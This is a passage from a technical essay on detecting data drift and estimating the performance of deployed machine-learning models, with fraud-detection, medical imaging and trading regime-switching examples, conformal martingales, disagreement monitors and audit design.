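In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at an Ontario hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. An MMD test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave, with some delay, but the model's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance, because monitoring performance alone misses drift. Their result also shows that drift can occur without a measurable loss of performance, though the average may have hidden some losses. In a simulated shift between hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores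 for individual diseases were more sensitive.

Sensitivity also varied in ways they could not explain. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the test detected it. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in male patients, however large they made it. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

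In a more controlled experiment, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues applied 30 image distortions, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, to the inputs of two public chest X-ray classifiers (*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, 2026). One monitor ran MMD on the network's internal representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the outputs, and raised an alarm in 97% of the model-distortion combinations. The same test on five of the outputs raised an alarm in 52%.

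Badea and colleagues then built a harmless shift. The last layer multiplies the representation h by a matrix W, so adding any δ for which Wδ = 0 leaves the outputs unchanged. They made six such changes, and the representation monitor raised an alarm every time while the output monitor never did. This is the case of the ignored feature again, in a real network. Both classifiers were less accurate than the researchers had required in advance, but the result was the same for two other models, which were more accurate.

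They also tested whether the size of a shift could predict its harm on unseen types of distortion. Their main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The change in the model's average predicted probabilities forecast the rise in the Brier score with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a forecast that ignored the monitors. The representation monitor did no better than that forecast, but it was best at predicting losses in AUC, so a team has to decide which kind of harm matters before it chooses a monitor.

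Input shifts can degrade a model's performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud-detection models over four successive periods, and every model got worse in each period. The study found no significant change in P(Y|X) and attributed the decline to changes in the inputs, although a nonsignificant result does not rule out a change in P(Y|X).

### Conformal test martingales and WATCH

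A conformal test martingale combines scores for single cases with the betting method described earlier. It gives each live case a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's prediction error, and compares that score with those of stored cases. The case's p-value is the share of scores that are at least as high. For example, if four of 99 stored cases have errors at least as large as the live case's, its p-value is about 5%. If nothing has changed, the live case is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

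A bettor then multiplies their wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

and chooses ε before seeing p. An ε of −1 is a bet on small p-values. A p-value of 0.05 then multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. For evenly spread p-values the average multiplier is 1, so the wealth is an e-process.

The standard version bets against any change, harmless ones included. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give each stored case a weight equal to how much more common such inputs have become. In the three-group example the weights would be 0.8, 1 and 1.5. If the weights are right and P(Y|X) is unchanged, the p-values are evenly spread again and the bettor stops winning. The monitor still raises an alarm after a concept shift, or when the live inputs are so unlike the stored ones that no weighting can match them. (The original proof lacked a condition, which a later version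 of the paper added. The condition holds for this use.)

A second martingale bets on the inputs alone. When its wealth passes a set level, the main monitor starts reweighting. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, a concept shift is likely, and if both do, Prinster and colleagues diagnose an extreme covariate shift. That rule could mislead a team when the inputs and their relation to the outputs change together.

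A test on US medical spending data changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained at least the intended 90% of true values, but the standard martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted martingale did not. On three datasets with a concept shift, the weighted martingale needed 116 to 190 cases to detect it, compared with 537 to 803 for the risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Most of that advantage disappeared when both methods kept restarting, as a long-running monitor should, with the weighted martingale taking 102 to 156 cases and the risk monitor 111 to 193.

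WATCH still needs outcomes because its main monitor scores prediction errors. Only the second martingale works without outcomes. A shift that reweighting can correct for may also still be harmful. In the three-group example, the weights are exact, so the main monitor should not raise an alarm even though the error rate rises from 6.5% to 8.3%. A team with a limit on total errors has to track those errors separately.

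### What traders check before the profits arrive

Traders can also learn about a strategy by checking its inputs, without waiting years for its returns. The most basic checks detect errors in the data feed, such as missing prices, prices that have stopped updating, or a two-for-one share split that looks like a 50% loss. An AI team can copy these checks directly to catch faults that aren't caused by a change in the world.

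Signal frequency is the number of trades a strategy generates in a given period. Suppose a strategy normally generates 20 a month, but only 8 this month. If signals arise independently, a count that low occurs by chance in about one month in 500. By comparison, a month of returns provides almost no evidence of whether a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 still works. Real signals cluster, so quiet months are more common than this estimate implies, and a quiet month may only reflect a calm market.

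The holding period can be more informative. For example, a strategy might buy shares after a sharp fall and sell them once they recover, usually within five days. If the average wait grows to eight days, prices are recovering more slowly, and the strategy relies on that recovery. In this case the holding period is an early, partial measure of the outcome.

Factor exposures show whether the strategy is still taking the risks its designers intended, and the trader can calculate them daily from current positions. For example, if a market-neutral strategy with 10% volatility develops a beta of 0.5 to a market with 16% volatility, its total volatility rises to about 13%. AXA Rosenberg's coding error disabled part of its risk management, so comparing intended and actual exposures might have revealed the error sooner.

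The machine-learning counterpart of exposures is the model's output, measured by the share of payments it blocks or its average predicted risk. The experiments by Rabanser and colleagues and by Badea and colleagues both support monitoring outputs, since a change that doesn't affect them can't alter a decision. The strategy's design also gives each of the traders' checks an expected value, so a deviation is easier to interpret than a significant result on one of 200 features. But a strategy can keep its usual signals, holding periods and exposures even after competitors have removed all its profit.

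### When an input monitor is worth running

The main benefit of monitoring inputs is faster detection when outcomes arrive slowly. Suppose the bank in the three-group example scores 1,000 payments a day and accepts one false alarm in 20 years. A CUSUM on the group shares, tuned to this shift, would detect it after roughly 350 payments, in less than half a day. A CUSUM on errors would need about 3,600 outcomes and raise its alarm six weeks and three or four days after the change. The benefit is even larger for credit models, for which du Pisanie and colleagues describe a 12-month outcome period. Where outcomes are plentiful and arrive within a day or two, an input monitor is mainly useful for catching broken data feeds and explaining a loss of accuracy.

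Input comparison can't be the only monitor, because a concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged. The evidence per case, D, is then zero, and no threshold or sample size will produce a timely alarm. Output monitors have the same limitation. For example, a monitor of the veterans' average predicted risk would have missed the fall in the actual rate.

An input alarm is best used as a reason to collect outcomes. Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a shift in the data, then for a fall in performance. Retraining automatically after every alarm is riskier. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that learn from a continuous stream of data. More correct alarms were associated with higher error in 12 of 29 configurations and with lower error in only 2, though the result depended on how the study counted a correct alarm.

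The fraud team could therefore monitor the share of payments it blocks and the few inputs that most affect its decisions, and set tolerances based on the errors it can accept. After an alarm, investigators would check a few hundred recent payments instead of waiting for disputes. The team should also audit a random sample of payments every month, even without an alarm, because a new fraud method that uses ordinary-looking payments would not trigger one.

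## Estimating performance with few or no known outcomes

The fraud team most wants to know how many decisions the model is now getting wrong, but an alarm from an input monitor doesn't measure this. The team could count the errors if it knew the outcomes, but these are often missing. A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), notes that labels can arrive late, never arrive, arrive only for some cases, or change because someone acted on the prediction. A bank has all of these problems. Besides the slow disputes and blocked payments described earlier, some cardholders never notice a small fraudulent charge, and a warning call can stop a fraud that the model had correctly predicted.

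### Why inputs alone cannot reveal every failure

In the previous section's three-group example, no test of the inputs could detect the fraudsters' trick. Comparing two possible worlds shows that the same limit applies to any monitor without live outcomes.

1. In both worlds, groups A, B and C have their usual shares and the payments within each group look the same as before. In the first world, the model is still wrong on 20% of group C. In the second, the trick has doubled that to 40%.
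2. A monitor without live outcomes can use the live payments, the model's outputs and any stored data, including old outcomes. The outputs depend only on the payments, and the stored data are the same in both worlds.
3. Anything the monitor calculates from this information therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, so on any given day an alarm is equally likely in either.
4. If the monitor averages one false alarm in 20 years in the first world, it also takes an average of 20 years to raise an alarm in the second.

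*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this argument. Even when the old data distribution and the new input distribution are known exactly, determining an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data requires assumptions that leave only one possible P(Y|X).

Two reasonable assumptions can give very different error estimates from the same inputs. In the earlier flu example, 11.4% of patients cough when 2% have flu, and a yes-or-no model should answer "no flu" for everyone. Suppose the share who cough rises to 17%. Under covariate shift, a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before, so 2.8% of patients have flu and the model's error rate is 2.8%. Under label shift, flu has become more common, and the 17% implies that 10% of patients have it, so the error rate is 10%. *Sequential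 changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes label shift to detect changes without labels. The records of coughing do not show which assumption is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that old labelled data and new inputs do not reveal how badly such an assumption fails.

### Estimates from old outcomes and from the model's confidence

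Importance weighting assumes covariate shift and reweights stored cases with known outcomes, as WATCH does. In the three-group example, it gives an estimated error rate of 8.3%, which is correct. If the fraudsters' trick appeared at the same time, the true rate would be 14.3%, but the estimate would still be 8.3%. A broken data feed can also make the estimate wrong. If the feed records large payments as small ones, the method reweights the cases as if customers' habits had changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out that research on performance estimation has mostly made strong assumptions about the source of a change, although population changes and data faults can occur together.

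Other estimates use the model's own probabilities. A model is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 90% happen 90% of the time. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 predictions a 90% probability of being correct, about 100 of them are wrong. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) applies this idea to the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision with the share of true cases it finds. The method assumes calibrated probabilities and no concept shift. If there is concept shift, the method can underestimate the change in performance because it measures only the part caused by the new mix of inputs.

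Neural networks are often overconfident even before the data changes, especially when some classes are rare. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore calibrate each class separately in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). In fraud detection, a single correction for all payments would mostly reflect the legitimate ones and could leave the probabilities for fraud badly wrong.

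Garg and colleagues use confidence only to set a cut-off, chosen so that the share of stored cases below it equals the model's known error rate. The share of live cases below the same cut-off is the estimated error rate. For example, if the fraud classifier has a known error rate of 5%, and 5% of stored payments have a confidence below 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If 8% of live payments fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 8%. On image and language benchmarks, they found this method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It works as long as confidence falls in step with accuracy. If the model confidently accepts fraudulent payments that use a new trick, the estimate stays at 5% while the actual error rate rises.

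### A second model that predicts errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's confidence-bound monitor to run without live outcomes. They trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case. On four tabular datasets, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but it could still separate many of the worst cases from the rest.

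The method uses stored cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that at most 20% of the cases above it have a low true error. It then counts the live cases above the cut-off and subtracts the share that were wrongly above it in the stored data. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the same quantity in the stored data.

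This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided wrongly included cases have not become more common since deployment. A harmless shift towards payments that merely look difficult would break that condition. The guarantee does not cover missed failures. Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on models that predict income from US census data, by applying each model to other states and years. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averaged the predicted errors, detected only 1%.

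### Disagreement between equally good models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data do not determine the answer. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so disagreement methods treat a rise in disagreement as a sign that performance has worsened.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built D3M, a monitor of this kind that works in three steps.

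1. **Train.** A neural network converts each input into a list of features. Its last layer produces a probability distribution over possible outputs instead of a single output. The deployed model uses the average of this distribution, and random draws from it act as alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** The team draws many random batches, of 50 cases for example, from held-out data of the healthy period. For each batch it generates many alternative sets of predictions, measures how often each set differs from the deployed model's predictions, and records the highest rate. These records show how much disagreement is normal.
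3. **Deploy.** The monitor makes the same calculation for each batch of live inputs. It raises an alarm if the highest rate is above, say, 95% of the recorded ones.

After calibration, D3M needs neither outcomes nor the training data, which is useful where privacy rules stop a hospital from keeping patient records alongside the model.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested D3M on three benchmarks where performance was known to fall, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. With batches of 50, it detected the fall in 99% of trials on tissue images from different hospitals and in 74% on a newly collected version of a standard set of photographs. On the photographs, an MMD test with a learned kernel detected the change in only 5% of trials, which is no better than chance. On heart-disease records, D3M detected the fall in 69% of trials, with large differences between runs, while a classifier trained to tell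 old data from new detected the change in 98%.

The hospital test used GEMINI, a dataset of stays in general internal medicine, and a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model was trained on patients from before 2018 and lost little or no performance in the following half-years. D3M rarely raised an alarm over this period, while tests that measure the distance between old and new inputs raised many. The data contained no harmful shift that had arisen naturally. Nguyen and colleagues created one by training a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixing patients over 85 into the test data. As the share of older patients grew, performance fell and D3M detected the shift more often. The other methods detected it too, so D3M's advantage in this data was that it raised fewer alarms about harmless changes.

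The theory behind D3M assumes no concept shift, meaning that the relation of outcomes to inputs stays the same. Under that assumption, a harmful shift implies that some equally good model disagrees with the deployed one more on the new inputs than on the old, because the true rule is such a model (if the network could represent it). The proof of the converse, that greater disagreement implies harm, requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between old and new inputs. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs, including the set on which the two models disagree, so disagreement cannot rise by more than the distance itself. The condition therefore cannot hold once the inputs have changed, and an alarm from D3M does not prove harm even without a concept shift.

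D3M can also miss harmful covariate shifts. If the deployed model is inaccurate, the alternatives may disagree with it more on the old data than on the new data. Nguyen and colleagues show that in this case the test has little power at any sample size.

In practice, D3M is close to a confidence-based method. It draws each alternative prediction at random from the model's probabilities, after adjusting how spread out they are. Without that adjustment, the draw would differ from the model's own prediction about 40% of the time when the model is 60% sure. When the model confidently misjudges a payment, the two almost never differ.

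A team can get more independent predictions by running separately trained models side by side. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that if the models were trained on the same biased data, a systematic concept shift affects them all and disagreement stays low. For example, two fraud models trained on last year's payments would both accept payments that use a fraud method new this year. A model trained on newer outcomes might reject them, but retraining takes weeks to months, so any warning would come late.

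### Many synthetic labels and a few true ones

With even a few true outcomes, a monitor can do without most of these assumptions. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2026, uses a small random sample of cases with true outcomes and many more cases without them. Another model, here called the labeller, supplies a synthetic label for every case. The synthetic error rate is the share of cases on which the deployed model's prediction differs from that label. The estimate of the true error rate is

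η × (synthetic error rate on cases without outcomes) + (true error rate on cases with outcomes) − η × (synthetic error rate on cases with outcomes)

where η sets how much weight the synthetic labels get. The two synthetic error rates have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased even if the labeller is bad. A good labeller makes it less noisy. This works only if the cases with outcomes are a random sample of the live cases. Disputed payments would not qualify, since customers dispute the charges they notice.

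Suppose the deployed model has an error rate of 10%. The labeller misses an error in 2.5% of all cases and marks a correct decision as an error in another 2.5%. With true labels alone, the variance per label is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With η = 1 and a very large number of cases without outcomes, the only remaining noise is in the correction. The correction is +1 for 2.5% of true labels, −1 for another 2.5% and 0 for the rest, so its variance per label is 0.05. The team therefore needs about 44% fewer true labels for the same precision. With 100 true labels, the standard error falls from 3 percentage points to 2.2.

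A smaller η does even better in this example. The variance is lowest when

η = covariance of true and synthetic errors / [(1 + n/N) × variance of synthetic errors]

where n is the number of cases with outcomes and N the number without. When N is very large, the best η is 0.72 and the variance falls to 0.043. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from the previous 60 steps, because choosing it from the current batch could bias the result. If the labeller is useless, the covariance is close to zero, and so is η. The method then relies almost entirely on the true labels.

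The method uses the same alarm rule as the risk monitor with confidence bounds, but builds both bounds around the new estimate. The limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm still holds for any type of shift, however inaccurate the labeller is. Like that monitor, the method reacts slowly to a failure after a long period of good performance.

In the experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, and the permitted chance of a false alarm was usually a generous 25%. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the true average error passed the alarm level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no live outcomes raised no alarm during the test. When a language model faced questions it could not answer, its average error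 passed the alarm level at step 280, and the prediction-powered and true-label monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. In this test, a better labeller brought the alarm forward much more, to step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1 but only to step 509 with labels from a model with 3 billion parameters.

The delay, measured from when the error passed the alarm level, was 20% shorter in the image test, 12% shorter in the first language test, and about a third shorter with GPT-4.1. These gains are smaller than would be expected from a 44% reduction in labels, because a single estimate can now fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and with η = 1 it can be anywhere from −1 to 2. The confidence bound has to allow for this wider range, which offsets part of the gain from lower variance.

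Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula for the delay shows the effect in the worked example. The table assumes a 10% error rate from the first day, 15 unlabelled cases per true label, a 20% chance that the lower bound is ever wrong, and the best setting of the bound for each method.

| Method | True labels needed, alarm level 6% | True labels needed, alarm level 9% |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 230 | 3,100 |
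| Synthetic labels with η = 1 | 260 | 2,400 |
| Synthetic labels with the η that minimises variance (0.68) | 210 | 2,000 |

Synthetic labels help most when the error rate is only slightly above the alarm level, which is when detection takes longest. When the error rate is far above that level, detection is quick without them, and they add little or even slow it down.

The guarantee also weakens if true labels don't arrive at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested a version for labels that arrive only at intervals. Between labels, this version relies on a bound calculated without outcomes, which depends on an assumption about how closely the substitute for the outcome tracks the real loss.

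### Designing the audit

A prediction-powered monitor needs a random sample of true outcomes, which the fraud team has to arrange for itself. Software should select payments for audit at random at the time of the model's decision, because staff who choose them later will tend to pick suspicious or easily checked cases. Reviewers should judge each payment without seeing the model's decision, which could influence theirs.

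The chance of selection can differ between groups as long as the team knows it and weights the results accordingly. In the three-group example, if auditors take a third of their sample from each group and weight the results by the groups' true shares, they need 23% fewer cases than with a simple random sample, because group C contains most of the errors. But every kind of payment must have some chance of selection, because if auditors never sample a group, the model could fail on it without affecting their results.

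Blocked payments need separate treatment because blocking a payment can keep the bank from learning whether it was fraudulent. To find out, the bank can let through a small, fixed share of the payments the model would block, chosen at random. Suppose the model would block 100 payments a day and the bank lets 2% of them through. It then learns about 60 outcomes a month, and each represents 50 such payments in the estimate. If 6 of the 60 turn out to be legitimate, the estimate is that about 10% of blocks are wrong, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. For large payments, where letting a fraud through would cost too much, staff can phone the cardholder instead.

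Without such a share, the team has to correct for the missing outcomes statistically. Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for both missing outcomes and covariate shift in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. On intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected for only one. The correction assumes that recorded features explain which outcomes are visible, so it would fail if staff had acted on unrecorded information.

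Delayed outcomes can make recent performance look too good, because a missed fraud counts as an honest payment until someone disputes it. The team should therefore group outcomes by payment date and compare each group with groups from when the model was working well, at the same number of days after payment. It can also get outcomes sooner by investigating the sampled payments immediately. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues describe substitutes for delayed outcomes, such as billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They caution that these can be noisy and become less reliable over time, so a team that uses one should follow some cases to the final outcome.

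Audits also use labels that could go to other work, such as testing possible repairs. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) counts both against a single label budget. A team deciding whether to replace the current model can save labels by checking only the payments on which the old and new models disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) notes that payments on which they agree add nothing to the difference between their error rates. Under realistic updates, two models agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases. If they agree on 95%, the team needs labels for only 50 of every 1,000 payments. Those labels show which model is better, but both models may be wrong about some of the other 950, so this comparison cannot replace the random audit.

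### Finding a score as unavoidable as profit and loss

Traders rarely need these methods because most positions have a new market price every day, so the profit or loss on each is a known outcome. Traders can also look up what a rejected trade would have earned, ignoring any effect the trade would have had on the price, whereas the bank has no such record for a payment it blocked. Assets that rarely trade are an exception, because their owners have to estimate the price.

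An AI system's score would be equally unavoidable if outcomes arrived automatically, for every case, from a source that neither the model nor its operators control. Forecasts of the next day's electricity demand meet this standard because meters record the actual demand. A bank's fraud losses meet it only partly, because they include the frauds the model missed but not the honest payments the model blocked.

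Some systems can be scored against part of their own input. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) analyses such a score for models that estimate the state of a radio channel. It compares the model's estimate with a noisy measurement withheld from the model. The average squared difference is the model's error plus the variance of the noise, so subtracting the noise variance leaves the error. The result is unbiased only if the estimate of the noise variance is also unbiased. If that estimate is too low, the model looks worse than it is. Withholding the measurement also gives the model less data than it has in normal use, so the score may differ from the error in deployment.

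Another option is to plant cases with known answers among the live ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated a radio link in which the phone sends one symbol known in advance for every 32 symbols of data. The receiver can immediately check whether it decoded the known symbol correctly. Both kinds of symbol travel through the same channel, so anything that distorts the data also distorts the known symbols. A bank could similarly plant copies of confirmed frauds among its live payments to detect a broken data feed quickly, but this would not reveal a new type of fraud, because the copies would still show the old methods.

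Random audits are the closest equivalent to profit and loss for most classifiers, but they are easier to neglect than a trading loss. One safeguard is to count an audited case as an error if its outcome is still missing after a deadline. If 5 of 100 audited payments were misclassified and another 5 have no outcome by the deadline, the reported error rate is 10% until someone finds the missing outcomes.

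## Inferring which regime the environment is in

Audits and outcome tests measure how well a model is doing. Traders also try to infer the state of the market itself, because many strategies earn money in some regimes and lose it in others. A bad month may be normal in a turbulent market, so a trader who knows the market has become turbulent can judge that month by a different standard, or stop the strategy until the regime ends.

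### Hamilton's Markov-switching model

Economists had a similar problem deciding whether recessions were distinct regimes or just runs of bad luck. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) models the growth of US output as switching between two hidden regimes, one with positive average growth and one with negative. The chance of switching depends only on the current regime, so the sequence of regimes is a Markov chain.

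Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, compared the model with the recession dates set by a National Bureau of Economic Research committee. In the quarters the committee classed as expansions, output grew at an average rate of 4.5% a year, and 95% of those quarters were followed by another quarter of expansion. Fitting the model to output without the committee's dates gave very similar values.

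The same model can describe volatility. Suppose daily market returns average about zero, with a volatility of 0.8% on calm days and 2% on stressed days. Each day, the market has a 1% chance of switching from calm to stress and a 3% chance of switching back. The current estimated probability of stress is 5%, and the next day the market falls by 3%. The Hamilton filter updates the probability in three steps.

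1. **Predict.** Before the new return arrives, the probability of stress is 5% × 97% + 95% × 1% = 5.8%.
2. **Compare.** Under the normal distribution, a 3% loss is 147 times as probable on a stressed day as on a calm one.
3. **Update.** Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 5.8 to 94.2 by 147. The new odds are about 9 to 1, so the probability of stress is 90%.

The next update starts from 90%. If three quiet days follow, each with a move of 0.5%, the probability falls to 77%, 58% and then 38%.

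This filter is closely related to the e-detector. If stress never ended and its daily chance of starting, p, were very small, the odds divided by p would follow the same rule as the e-detector's combined wealth. That rule is also the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko describe a study by Ergashev in which the procedure detected turning points in the US business cycle sooner than CUSUM, at the same risk of false alarms. The Markov model also allows a return to calm.

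### Fast for volatility, slow for predictive power

The 3% loss is informative because the two regimes differ so much in volatility. Suppose instead that volatility is always 1% and the regimes differ only in average daily return, +0.05% in the good regime and −0.05% in the bad one. A 3% loss is then only 1.35 times as probable in the bad regime as in the good one. With the same switching chances, it raises the probability of the bad regime from 5.8% to 7.7%.

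By the CUSUM formulas given earlier, a monitor that gives one false alarm in ten years takes about 370 trading days on average to detect this fall in the mean, even though the fall takes the Sharpe ratio from about 0.8 to −0.8. Such a monitor would detect the jump from calm to stressed volatility in four or five days. Regime models therefore detect sudden changes in volatility much faster than changes in predictive power.

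Many traders use a rolling average instead of a filter. A longer window makes the average less noisy but also makes it more likely that the regime changed during the window. *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* (Pambukyan and Nersisyan, 2026) proves that, for two regimes with Markov switching, the average indicates the wrong current regime exactly half the time when the oldest and newest days in the window belong to different regimes.

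For the two average returns above, their bounds imply that a window of about 225 days is close to the best choice if the mean switches once every 1,000 days on average. That window still identifies the wrong regime on 27% to 34% of days. When switches are very rare and noise is normally distributed, the best rolling window makes twice as many errors as a filter that knows the true model. With symmetric switching, an average that gives recent days more weight makes at most 1.39 times as many errors as that filter.

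### Models that do not assume recurring regimes

A structural-break test checks whether the coefficients of a relation have changed. With Gregory Chow's 1960 version, an analyst might regress monthly returns on a trading signal separately before and after a suspected break date, then test whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. This tests the learned regularity directly, which a volatility model doesn't do. But Chow's test is designed for a single check on a finished dataset.

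Chu, Stinchcombe and White developed a live version in *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996). Their method first fits the relation on a period without a break. One version of the test then adds up the forecast errors on new data and raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary that widens over time. With a long enough initial period, this limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to roughly a chosen level, such as 5%. As with the single bettor, the test takes longer to detect a break that comes late.

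Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Adams and MacKay introduced in 2007, estimates the time since the last change, called the run length. It assigns a probability to every possible run length and updates these probabilities according to how well each run length predicted the latest observation. The user supplies the chance of a change at each step and a range of plausible behaviour afterwards, but doesn't need to describe the new regime exactly.

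Three of the ten payments worked through by hand earlier were errors. If all error rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely after a change, this sequence is 8.7 times as probable after a change as it is at the old rate of 5%. But if changes occur once in 10,000 payments on average, the odds that one occurred just before the first of these ten are still only about 1 to 1,150.

Statistical jump models assign each day to the regime whose typical features it most resembles, but charge a penalty for every switch. They minimise

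total distance of the days from their regimes' centres + λ × number of switches

With λ = 0, the statistical jump model is ordinary k-means clustering, which ignores the order of the days. Raising λ, the penalty for switching regimes, gives longer regimes. *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals* (Shu, Yu and Mulvey, 2024) uses one feature for recent downside risk and two for recent return relative to that risk. On the S&P 500 from 1982 to 2023, its jump model switched 9.7 times a year with no penalty, 2.7 times with a penalty of 5 and 0.5 times with a penalty of 70. A hidden Markov model, the general term for models like Hamilton's, switched 8.5 times a year, and still twice a year after smoothing over 20 days. *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) uses a version of the jump model that also gives more weight to features that separate the regimes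 well.

### Why regime charts look better than live monitors

The probabilities above are filtered, meaning that each uses only data up to that day. Published charts of past regimes often show smoothed probabilities, which also use later data. The table continues the example with ten quiet days, each with a 0.5% move, after the 3% loss.

| Day | Probability of stress, calculated that day | Probability for the same day, calculated after the ten quiet days |
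|---|---|---|
| Day before the loss | 5% | 28% |
| Day of the loss | 90% | 34% |
| First quiet day | 77% | 16% |
| Second quiet day | 58% | 7% |
| Third quiet day | 38% | 4% |

A trader who sold whenever the live probability exceeded 50% would have sold on the day of the loss and bought back three days later. The smoothed chart shows no switch. If ten days with moves of 2% had followed the loss instead, the smoothed probability for the day before it would be over 80%. The chart would then seem to show a warning before the loss, although the live model gave a probability of only 5% that day.

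Waiting for a little more data can be a reasonable compromise between speed and accuracy. Hamilton estimates the probability of recession in each quarter after seeing one more quarter of data. He has published these estimates since 2005 without revising them, and they have tracked the official recession dates closely. Estimates for earlier years used the output figures available at the time, because statistical agencies later revise them.

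Refitting the model can also change what a regime means. Nalewaik (2006) fitted Markov-switching models to data as it stood at the time and found that, over about two decades, the low-growth regime increasingly meant growth around zero rather than shrinking output. If a monitor refits its regimes, old and new alarms for the same named regime can therefore refer to different conditions, which makes them hard to compare.

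### Detection in real time

The jump model built by Shu and colleagues detected both the start and the end of the early 2020 stock market crash about half a month late. They call this delay typical of their results and cite an earlier study with a median delay of 25 calendar days. Selling on the model's signal would have avoided a drawdown of about 20%, but would not necessarily have raised the return, because the model also missed part of the rebound.

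In a test on data from 1990 to 2023, a strategy held the S&P 500 in good regimes and safe government debt in bad ones, allowing for trading costs and a one-day delay. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.68 when a jump model identified the regimes and 0.54 when a hidden Markov model did, compared with 0.48 for holding the index throughout. The jump model also reduced the largest drawdown from 55% to 27%. The hidden Markov model produced many short-lived regimes, which increased trading costs.

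The gain in the Sharpe ratio over the index is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be luck. The gains were similar for German and Japanese stocks, which makes luck less likely. The reduction in risk is more convincing, since volatility is much easier to measure than average return.

In simulations, such models often miss changes. Lyu and Lee (2026), in *Scale or speed?*, simulated markets with three volatility levels and allowed each detector about one false alarm per 1,000 days. CUSUM detected 23% of changes within 100 days and a hidden Markov filter detected 18%, compared with about 9% for random alarms at the same rate. The average delay for detected changes was about 64 days. When two or five false alarms per 1,000 days were allowed, the hidden Markov filter did better than CUSUM.

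These delays are much longer than the four or five days calculated above because volatility in the simulation changed gradually, taking about two months to move halfway to its new level. The filter was better at recognising regimes than at signalling their start. Its accuracy averaged 72% across the three regimes, compared with 33% for guessing.

On real US stock data, a classifier using the filter's probabilities predicted whether the next month's volatility would be low, medium or high with 56.1% accuracy, averaged over the three classes. Assuming that the next month would be like the last gave 55.8%. In other developed markets, that assumption was slightly more accurate than the classifier.

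A trader who has estimated the probability of stress must also decide when to act. *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models* (Engelund, 2026) treats this as a separate decision that weighs the penalties for false alarms, delay and choosing the wrong regime. In simulations, the resulting rule could do better than simpler rules that treat estimates of the hidden variables as exact.

### Adjusting tolerances to the regime

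A regime model can be used to account for changing noise. In the calm-and-stress example, a quarter of all days are stressed in the long run. Suppose a monitor is designed to detect a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the average daily return, with one false alarm in ten years. Its average delay is about 460 trading days if it weights all days equally, but about 330 if it gives less weight to stressed days, whose returns have higher variance and so provide weaker evidence. The shorter delay assumes that the filter always identifies the regime correctly and that the average return falls equally in both regimes.

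The fraud team can use the same idea. Suppose fraud attacks come in large groups only during the holiday season, when the divisor of 3.4 from the earlier example applies. For 1,000 payments at a healthy error rate of 5%, the two-standard-error range then widens from 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points on either side. This wider allowance for chance reduces false alarms, but the team should leave the limit for harm unchanged.

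### Reusing models when conditions return

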